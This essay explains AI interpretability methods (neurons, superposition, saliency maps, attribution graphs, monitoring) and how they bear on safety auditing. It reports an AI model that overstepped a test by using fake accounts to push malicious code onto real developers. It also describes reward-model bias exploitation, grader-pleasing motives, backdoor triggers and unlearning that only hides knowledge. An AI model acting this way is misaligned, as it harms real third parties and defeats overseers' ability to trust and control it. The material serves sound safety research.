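Descriptions this small exist for single behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. A person could step through 100 neurons, but those neurons cover only one rule of grammar.

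### Explaining every part

Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A node in a medical decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A weight in a linear model represents the strength of the association between an input and the prediction. Some linear models are not decomposable because engineers have processed their inputs so heavily that a reader can't interpret them.

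Language models do well on that condition, since their inputs are words and pieces of words. Their individual calculations are also simple. The parameters are harder to explain, because a weight deep inside the network connects two unlabeled numbers, and nobody can explain the weight without knowing what those numbers represent.

Decomposability is the level closest to the aim of reverse engineering, but Lipton takes the parts as given. A decision tree is already divided into nodes, while much of the work of reverse engineering a network is choosing the parts. Lipton warns that an intuitive reading of a part can be fragile. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model's inputs also identify people who are old, very young or immunodeficient.

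SAE features have proved similarly fragile. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post from September 2026, says that different teams mapping the same model's features reported different results. A feature researchers had labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

### Three features in two neurons

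Researchers turned to SAEs because of polysemantic neurons and superposition. The smallest example of superposition has two neurons and three features. Say the features are that a text is about cars, about dogs or about taxes. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

- cars: (1, 0)
- dogs: (−0.5, 0.87)
- taxes: (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of the two neurons. When several features are present, their directions add up. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds the two products, and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

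| The text is about | Activations | Reading for cars | Reading for dogs | Reading for taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cars and dogs | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a text contains one feature, the readings are correct. With two, both features read at half strength, and with all three, the directions cancel and the text appears to contain none of them. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, the readings are wrong in about 1% of the texts that contain any of them, compared with 57% if each occurs in half of all texts.

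*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an earlier post on the same blog, describes this triangle. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) explains the research behind it, in which a team at Anthropic trained toy networks on data whose true features they knew. The networks reduced their errors by compressing several features into overlapping directions. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites mathematical bounds suggesting that a well-trained layer of width *d* can compute with up to about *d*² features, ignoring logarithmic factors, or around a million features for a width of 1,000.

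Both neurons in the triangle are polysemantic. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose the network has only two features, with cars at (0.71, 0.71) and dogs at (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. The network has enough dimensions for both features, but they don't line up with its neurons.

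Most researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to study. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the field's consensus as being that interpretation has to move beyond the neuron.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

That same month, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence, including evidence Cammarata had helped publish in *Zoom In*. The best-known example is the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, which Cammarata now thinks detects V shapes. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The essay also reinterprets the circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons. No later part of the network uses that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the right shape.

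Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron develops during training by building on what it already detects. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might take it for an arbitrary mixture.

A neuron can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counts each side, or pole, separately. In the audit, 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A footnote explains how much these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When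 Cammarata examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

The older figure of 1.7% came from a much stricter test. In 2023 a project at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL, and checked how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 1.7% represents 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, those whose explanations accounted for more than half the variation in their activations. A neuron with one main meaning could still fail, because knowing that meaning isn't enough to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The model was the same but the test was different,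 so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better tools and how much from an easier standard.

In a companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported firmer numbers for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the network, the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. For strong activations, predictions made from the descriptions also repaired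 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. A later paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though it would look polysemantic from its activations alone. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

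### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda finds the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the cat-and-car neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The question is hard to settle because some people could count that as one meaning and others as two.

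A clever enough observer can find a theme in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that Italy manufactures all of them. That could be a discovery or a rationalisation. We can find out by testing whether the neuron responds to other Italian products, and the dobermann and the snail test the V shape in the same way. The companion paper answers this objection better than the essay does because its descriptions also make predictions.

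This answer is incomplete, because telling a passage about the Titanic from random text is fairly easy, and a description could pass that test while missing a neuron's second function. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe a Colorado neuron that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. For most purposes a rare mode hardly matters, but an examiner looking for hidden behaviour needs to find such modes. The 2.9% increase in error is also limited as evidence because it is an average. A behaviour that appears in one text in a million could depend entirely on weak activations without noticeably affecting the average.

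There is also evidence that parts other than single neurons are worth finding. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the early layers of the model that Cammarata reinterprets, and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, describes another candidate in *the world inside neural networks*, which reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as loops in activation space.

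Readable neurons would not get rid of superposition. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running total for the current token. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its running total has only 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of the neurons each had a separate meaning, more than 200,000 directions would have to share those dimensions, and they could not all be at right angles. Cammarata may therefore be right about where to look but wrong that networks rarely pack unrelated things together.

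The strongest praise came from an OpenAI employee, who predicted that people would remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The reported talks are a reason to discount the praise a little, but not the findings. The work from several groups makes a good case that neurons are usable parts, though it does not yet show that anyone can write a complete list of what they do.

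### Understanding the training algorithm

Algorithmic transparency is about the procedure that produces a model. With a linear model, Lipton writes, people understand the shape of the error surface, which gives the error for every possible setting of the parameters. They can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data they have not seen yet. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight *w*, and should output 6 when the input is 2. The error is

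(2*w* − 6)²

which has a single lowest point, at *w* = 3. Now put two weights in a row, as a network with two layers does. The error becomes

(2*uv* − 6)²

and every pair whose product is 3 fits perfectly, including 1 and 3, or 2 and 1.5. Networks have this property on an enormous scale. A branch of mathematics called singular learning theory studies which of the equally good solutions learning favours. But its theorems are about an idealised statistical learner, and how far they apply to the algorithms that developers use is unsettled.

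In the two-weight example, all the solutions behave identically, so the choice between them is harmless. The choice matters when solutions behave the same in training but differently elsewhere. Suppose a model scores possible answers with two weights, one for how much an answer helps the user and one for how much it pleases the grader. If every answer in the training data does both or neither, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. A model with weights (1, 0) scores answers only on helping the user, while a model with weights (0, 1) scores them only on pleasing the grader, and more tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two models.

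The usual training method would change both weights in this toy model by the same amount. If they start at (0, 0), they end at (0.5, 0.5), and if they start at (0.8, 0), they end at (0.9, 0.1). The motive therefore depends on the starting point. Someone who understands the algorithm can calculate it in advance for this toy model, but nobody can do so for a language model.

Instead, researchers watch what forms during training and infer what they can, as they did with induction heads and the modular-addition network. Cammarata's essay adds a 2026 result about what affects the outcome. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements that other engineers had devised to help deep layers learn. Cammarata then judged 99–100%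 of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, the smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to unrelated things. This is one person's judgement of an image classifier, but it suggests that developers' design choices can make a model much easier or harder to read.

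The research closest to studying motives compares a model before and after further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that researchers had given hidden triggers and models that had begun to misbehave much more broadly after training on a narrow task. It found that the further training reused functions the neurons already had. Comparing the two versions neuron by neuron also helped auditors find the hidden behaviour.

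Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who saw only the lower test scores would believe the training had worked.

All of this explains a training run after it has finished, but Lipton's standard requires a guarantee beforehand. By that standard, deep learning is about as opaque as it was in 2016.

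### Which level each safety question needs

| Safety question | Level it needs | What researchers can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model behave well because it recognised a test? | Decomposability, for the parts that represent being tested | Suppress some of the recognition and see what changes |
| Why did an agent take a forbidden action? | Decomposability, for the parts active at the time | Give partial accounts, which need checking by other methods |
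| Has unlearning removed dangerous knowledge? | Decomposability, before and after the training | Compare neurons and find some of what remains |
| Could the model do something harmful that nobody has thought to look for? | Simulatability, by way of a complete description | Answer only for very small networks |
| Will the next training run produce the same motive? | Algorithmic transparency | Experiment on small or deliberately flawed models |

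Explaining every part would not by itself make a model simulatable. Even with a perfect label on each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an examiner would have about 47 billion pairs of neurons to consider, and Nanda's worry about neurons for pointed objects and socks concerns pairs. Larger combinations are far more numerous. Most of them surely do nothing interesting, but an examiner who wants to rule out hidden behaviour can't justify ignoring them from a list of labels alone.

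Developers retrain their models often, and a neuron may stand for something different in the next version, so the examiner also has to redo the work on decomposability for each new model or show that the old labels still hold. Only an understanding of training would let a company say anything about a model's motives before the model exists.

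## Local and global explanation

A refused loan applicant wants an explanation of one decision, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call local interpretability. A regulator who suspects the bank of turning people down because of where they live needs global interpretability, which means knowing the general pattern in the bank's decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that people need local interpretability to justify a decision, and global interpretability for scientific understanding or for detecting bias.

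This pairing omits safety, one of their five reasons for wanting explanations. Their closest example is the search for sensor readings that would make a self-driving car leave the road. This search concerns particular inputs, but nobody knows yet which ones, so it is unclear whether a local or a global explanation would help.

### The slope at one image

The saliency map is a standard example of a local explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model of an image, in which the size of each pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network's score is far more complicated, but very close to one particular image *I*(0) it behaves roughly like a linear model:

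*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* is the derivative of *S* at *I*(0)

Here *S*(*I*) is the network's score for a class such as "cat", and *b* is a constant. The list *w* has one entry for every pixel and colour channel, which gives how fast the score rises as that value increases. The brightness of the map at row *i* and column *j* is the largest entry for that pixel, ignoring signs:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = maximum over colour channels *c* of |*w*(*i*, *j*, *c*)|

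The computation takes a single backward pass through the network, so it is very fast.

The same paper uses the same derivative for something much closer to a global explanation. Simonyan and colleagues start with a blank image and repeatedly adjust it to increase *S*(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖², where the second term stops the pixel values from growing without limit. The result is a picture of the class as the network has learned it, independent of any particular photograph.

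Lipton warns that a saliency map may change completely if a single pixel changes. This can happen, for example, in a network with two input pixels whose score is the larger of their values.

- At (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51 and the map is (1, 0).
- At (0.49, 0.50), the score is 0.50 and the map is (0, 1).

The score has hardly changed, but the map now highlights the other pixel. Both maps are correct, because each gives the true slope at its own point. A linear model has the same weights everywhere, so its map is the same at every point.

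Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, produced this effect on purpose in real image classifiers. They searched for changes to a photograph that were too small to see and kept the predicted label the same, but altered the map as much as possible. One version of the attack moved the map's centre of mass, and another pushed the highlighting into a chosen region. In tests on a sample of 512 correctly classified photographs, plain gradients and two refinements, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, were all vulnerable. They explain this much as in the two-pixel case, by noting that a deep network's decision boundary has many bends and that the slope can change direction sharply near a bend.

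The effect can occur without an attacker. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that adding random noise to handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's confidence but considerably changed the explanations, especially LIME's.

Ghorbani and colleagues worry about a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor would be treating the model's gradient at one image as a fact about the tumour. A safety examiner could make a similar mistake by treating an explanation of one harmless output as evidence about the next output.

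### Tracing one prompt

Mechanistic researchers often talk about understanding a model, which sounds global. But one of their most detailed methods is also local. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to make one:

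1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does, producing the layer's output from its input by way of a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Put these features in place of the model's MLP neurons. The result is called the replacement model, and it is far from perfect. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half the test cases. (The researchers had left out easy cases, where the original was at least 80% confident.)
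3. Choose a prompt and correct the replacement model for it. The researchers run the original model, copy its attention patterns and some scaling factors, and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The outputs now match exactly, because the corrections make them match.
4. Calculate the arrows between features. The arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength *A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*), where *a*(*s*) is how active the source is on this prompt and *w* is the weight of the connection.
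5. Remove the parts that matter least. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The usual settings cut the number of nodes to about a tenth and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role. The researchers group them by hand.

With the attention patterns fixed, the values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature (activity 2, weight 1.5), 0.5 from a "state" feature and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.9, and about a tenth of that comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

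Lindsey and colleagues call the corrected replacement model "local" because its error nodes and attention patterns differ from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Simonyan and colleagues' formula for the saliency map is such an approximation. An attribution graph contains far more detail than a saliency map, but it is similarly tied to its input, and it describes a surrogate model.

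The labels "local" and "global" are easy to misapply. A model computes a new attention pattern for every input, so a description of one pattern is local, though a summary of how an attention head behaves across many texts could be global. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) nevertheless gives attention patterns as an example of what a global explanation describes.

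### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the attribution graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying the name of a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

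The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the middle step should not have produced the capital of California.

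These tests are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the greatest effect. They also held earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees that some of the effects on other features will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models more systematically by disturbing both in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

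There is also reason to doubt the direct route from Dallas to Austin. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model with a known multi-step circuit. Cross-layer transcoders could rewrite this circuit as a sum of single-step circuits that produced the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Preliminary evidence suggests that something similar happens in real language models. If it happened with Haiku, the direct route is more suspect than the route through Texas, because the bias removes intermediate steps rather than inventing them.

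Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Some failures are predictable because the method copies the attention patterns, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. The older account of induction heads is better here because it explains how a model finds the right word to copy.

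Another failure matters more for safety. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a program that steals passwords. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This did not surprise them, since the prompt was so unlike typical ones, but safety examiners often need to understand unusual prompts.

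Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated and extended the method in a joint project between Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes images as well as text, still one prompt at a time.

### Circuits for a family of inputs

Most circuit research has a wider scope than a single prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe its aim as finding the circuits behind specific behaviours or capabilities. An induction-head circuit, for example, applies to any text that repeats an earlier sequence, but it accounts for far less than everything the model does. Its scope is a family of inputs, so neither "local" nor "global" describes it well.

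Ameisen and colleagues' work on addition shows how an explanation of one prompt can be extended to a family of prompts. They began with the graph for 36 + 59. Haiku works along several paths at once, unlike the small modular-addition network, which used a single procedure. One path estimates the size of the answer, while another uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91.

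To see whether these features worked the same way on other prompts, the researchers ran every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 (10,000 prompts) and plotted each feature's activity on a grid. The plots exposed mistakes in the labels they had given features after reading ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to a 6 and a 9 in the question. Researchers will probably make more mistakes with features for refusing a request than they did with addition, because nobody can test every possible request.

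A circuit's boundaries can also be hard to find. Lindsey and colleagues found some of the same addition features active in very different texts that happened to require adding. They could not have predicted those texts from the 10,000 sums. Known task circuits are still useful for checking newer methods. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tests attribution graphs on the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 Small because earlier researchers had worked out its circuit.

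A truly global version would describe the connections between features without reference to any prompt. Transcoders do provide such weights, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to understand. Millions of features write to the same running total, so even features that are never active together can have a strong connection on paper. To filter these out, the researchers multiply each weight *V* by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

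*V* × (average of *a*(*s*) × *a*(*t*)) / (average of *a*(*t*))

This makes the connections much easier to read, but it can hide a dangerous connection that is rarely active. Suppose a trigger feature is active on one token in ten million and switches on a feature for writing code, which is active on one token in a hundred. If both have strength 1 whenever they are active, the fraction is 0.0000001 / 0.01, or one in 100,000. The trigger's connection would almost certainly be left off any list short enough to read. Leaving it out makes sense if the goal is to learn how the model usually writes code, but not if the goal is to find the trigger.

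### The argument for holistic explanation

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety needs a kind of explanation that XAI does not usually provide. They are philosophers, and they describe XAI's usual practice as "divide and conquer": researchers develop many methods and match one to each situation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

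1. To make sure that an AI system is safe, people have to anticipate how it will behave in new situations, because they cannot test it on every possible input.
2. XAI methods applied separately to particular cases do not let them do this, even if someone collects all the results.
3. An account of how the parts of the trained system work together does.
4. Safety therefore requires holistic explanation, meaning an account of the model's whole functional organisation.

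Kästner and Crook stress that "holistic" does not mean the same as "global". A partial dependence plot is a global method that shows how a model's average output changes as one input varies. The loan network from the LIME example refuses 90% of applicants with both large debts and a missed payment, and 10% of everyone else. Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment. The average refusal rate is 50% when everyone's debts are set to "large" and 10% when they are set to "small", so the plot shows large debts adding 40 percentage points. But large debts add 80 points for people who have missed a payment and nothing for the rest, so the 40-point figure is wrong for every applicant. Although the plot covers the whole model, it does not show the model's rule that large debts matter only in combination with a missed payment.

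Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers could make it misidentify objects by sticking written labels on them. For example, it identified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and that highlighting the label in the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once they knew about these neurons, they could easily explain and predict the mistake.

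The claim that safety requires prediction is mostly right, though Kästner and Crook ask for more than some of their evidence supports. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires a person overseeing a high-risk system to properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it and be able to intervene. An overseer could arguably do all this without knowing the system's complete organisation. People also keep some machines safe by stopping them in time, without predicting the failure.

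The criticism of case-by-case methods is fair but a little too strong. A dozen saliency maps of objects with written labels attached, each highlighting the label, would let an examiner guess that CLIP relies on written words. LIME similarly exposed a general fault in the newsgroup classifier. Local methods can help people generalise from a failure they have already found, but they are less help in finding the first example, because someone has to think of putting a label on an apple.

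Kästner and Crook also say that mechanistic interpretability differs from other approaches in how researchers coordinate their methods, rather than in the methods themselves. The Dallas study fits this description. Each graph is local, but the researchers used one prompt to form a hypothesis and a second to test it. So the criticism applies less to local explanations than to using them in isolation.

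The step to holistic explanation is the weakest in Kästner and Crook's argument. Knowledge of one kind of neuron made CLIP's mistake predictable. Their detailed case study, the curve detectors in InceptionV1, covers about 50,000 parameters in the early layers. Both cases support the more modest conclusion that partial knowledge of a mechanism can help people predict new behaviour. Only a complete account would reveal whether CLIP has other weaknesses of this sort, as Kästner and Crook could reply, but people must also be able to use such an account to make predictions. Lindsey and colleagues found that even in relatively simple contexts, a faithful description of what Haiku does apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". A complete account of a large model might therefore be true but no help in predicting what the model will do.

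### One prompt in ten million

Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in ten million, and an examiner explains its behaviour on 10,000 prompts chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them triggers the harmful behaviour is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the examiner would need about 30 million prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained researcher can usually understand an attribution graph within one to two hours, when the method works. At that rate, 10,000 graphs would take one person five to ten years of full-time work. Meanwhile, a service that handled a billion prompts a day would produce the harmful behaviour about 100 times a day.

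The calculation is optimistic in assuming that prompts arrive at random. People who want to make a model misbehave search for the prompts that work, and they share them.

It may be too pessimistic in another way, because a rare behaviour can have a cause that is present all the time. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of Haiku trained, like the one in the NLA audit, to exploit supposed biases of reward models. A feature that represented these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they removed the conversation format. An examiner could have come across this feature on almost any ordinary prompt, but would not find a mechanism that stays inactive until a rare trigger appears this way. Lindsey and colleagues caution that if their present methods found no problem in a model, this would be only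 very modest evidence of its safety.

Global explanations have the opposite weakness and can miss rare behavior. Let harm(*x*) be 1 if the model does something harmful on input *x*, and 0 otherwise. A local explanation concerns one value of *x*. A description of general patterns reflects something closer to the average, which here is 0.0000001 and looks like zero. The safety examiner wants to know the maximum over every input the model could receive, which is 1. "Local" and "global" indicate how many inputs an explanation covers, so an explanation of either kind can be entirely accurate without mentioning the worst input.

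The examiner can avoid part of this problem by having software check every run while the model is in use. Each check is local, since it concerns only what the model is doing at that moment. But because the software checks every run instead of a sample, it will also cover the one harmful run in ten million. Such a monitor can be useful without explaining the whole model, so Kästner and Crook are wrong if they mean that explanations of single cases can't contribute to safety.

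Because harmful runs are so rare, false alarms are still a problem. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every harmful run, and the developer will need a quick way to sort them. The monitor also has to detect the problem on an input that may look like nothing in its training data, as the scrambled request for malware did to the transcoder. And it can detect the problem only when the harmful prompt arrives, whereas a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know beforehand.

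## Explanations for users, developers and overseers

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability relative to a person, but they do not divide people into users and developers. Under "nature of user expertise", they list decision-makers, scientists, compliance and safety engineers, data scientists and machine-learning researchers, all of whom use the explanation, whether or not they built the model. The list leaves out people who are subject to a model's decision, such as a refused loan applicant. Expertise affects which explanation suits a user. A doctor who knows that autism and ADHD are both developmental conditions can treat them as one unit, and may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts to a smaller, more opaque one.

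### From two audiences to six roles

The division between developers and users became common in the years that followed. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) calls them "the two dominant groups" and recommends explanations for other people too. The term "user" was broad by then. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes four communities, and its user community includes the person operating a tool, the director of the company that bought it, and the company's clients. The other three communities, which include developers and theorists, wrote most of the research on explanation, and users generally did not contribute.

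*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposed a finer division into six roles. Creators build a system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people affected by those decisions, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used in training. Examiners test a system for safety or compliance, audit it, or investigate it after something goes wrong. One person can have several roles, and their interests may conflict. For example, a refused loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that applicants who understand the system too well will game it.

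Later schemes group stakeholders differently. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, identified the roles of model builder, breaker and consumer in industry. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed what each class of stakeholder wants, and *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists their classes as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such lists mix up what people know with what they need. An auditor might want to examine single cases or features without having the expertise of the model builders for whom such debugging tools are supposedly made.

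That objection matters when explanations are used for safety. Someone who sorts explanations by audience will tend to give the circuit diagram to the developer and the short summary to everyone else, including the outside auditor who most needs to check the developer's account.

### Who received the explanations

While these schemes describe who ought to get explanations, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues studied who actually got them in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), using interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and around 30 described how their organisations used them.

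Machine-learning engineers were the most common recipients of explanations, which they mostly used to debug their own models. Of the eight deployments the paper summarises, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people the models were used to assess. In the loan example, the officer saw which entries on the form had mattered, but the applicant did not. All eight deployments used local methods, and no interviewee reported deploying a global one.

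The organisations kept explanations internal partly because the methods often picked up accidental correlations and domain experts disagreed with the results. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could leak private training data. At a few organisations, explanation was mainly something executives wanted, and it became a formality.

The sample is small, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to one non-profit, the Partnership on AI, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of explanations reached engineers across industry. But it does undermine the contrast between XAI for the public and mechanistic interpretability for specialists, because in practice both served specialists.

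Specialists wanted different things from explanations. Many organisations used the judgement of domain experts as the standard and tried to bring the model's explanations closer to it. That makes some sense for a loan model, because an experienced loan officer knows what a bad risk looks like. A safety examiner has no such standard, and the most useful explanation may be one that contradicts what everybody expected of the model.

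Bhatt and several others followed up with a day-long workshop for academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) summarises the workshop. Lists of stakeholders have kept growing since. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) includes advocacy groups, insurers and verification bodies, and places the last two between developers and regulators.

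### Explaining an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

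Tomsett and colleagues' roles fit the incident fairly well, with one exception.

| Role | The refused loan | The Mythos 5 test |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender or a contractor | Anthropic |
| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | AISI's testers |
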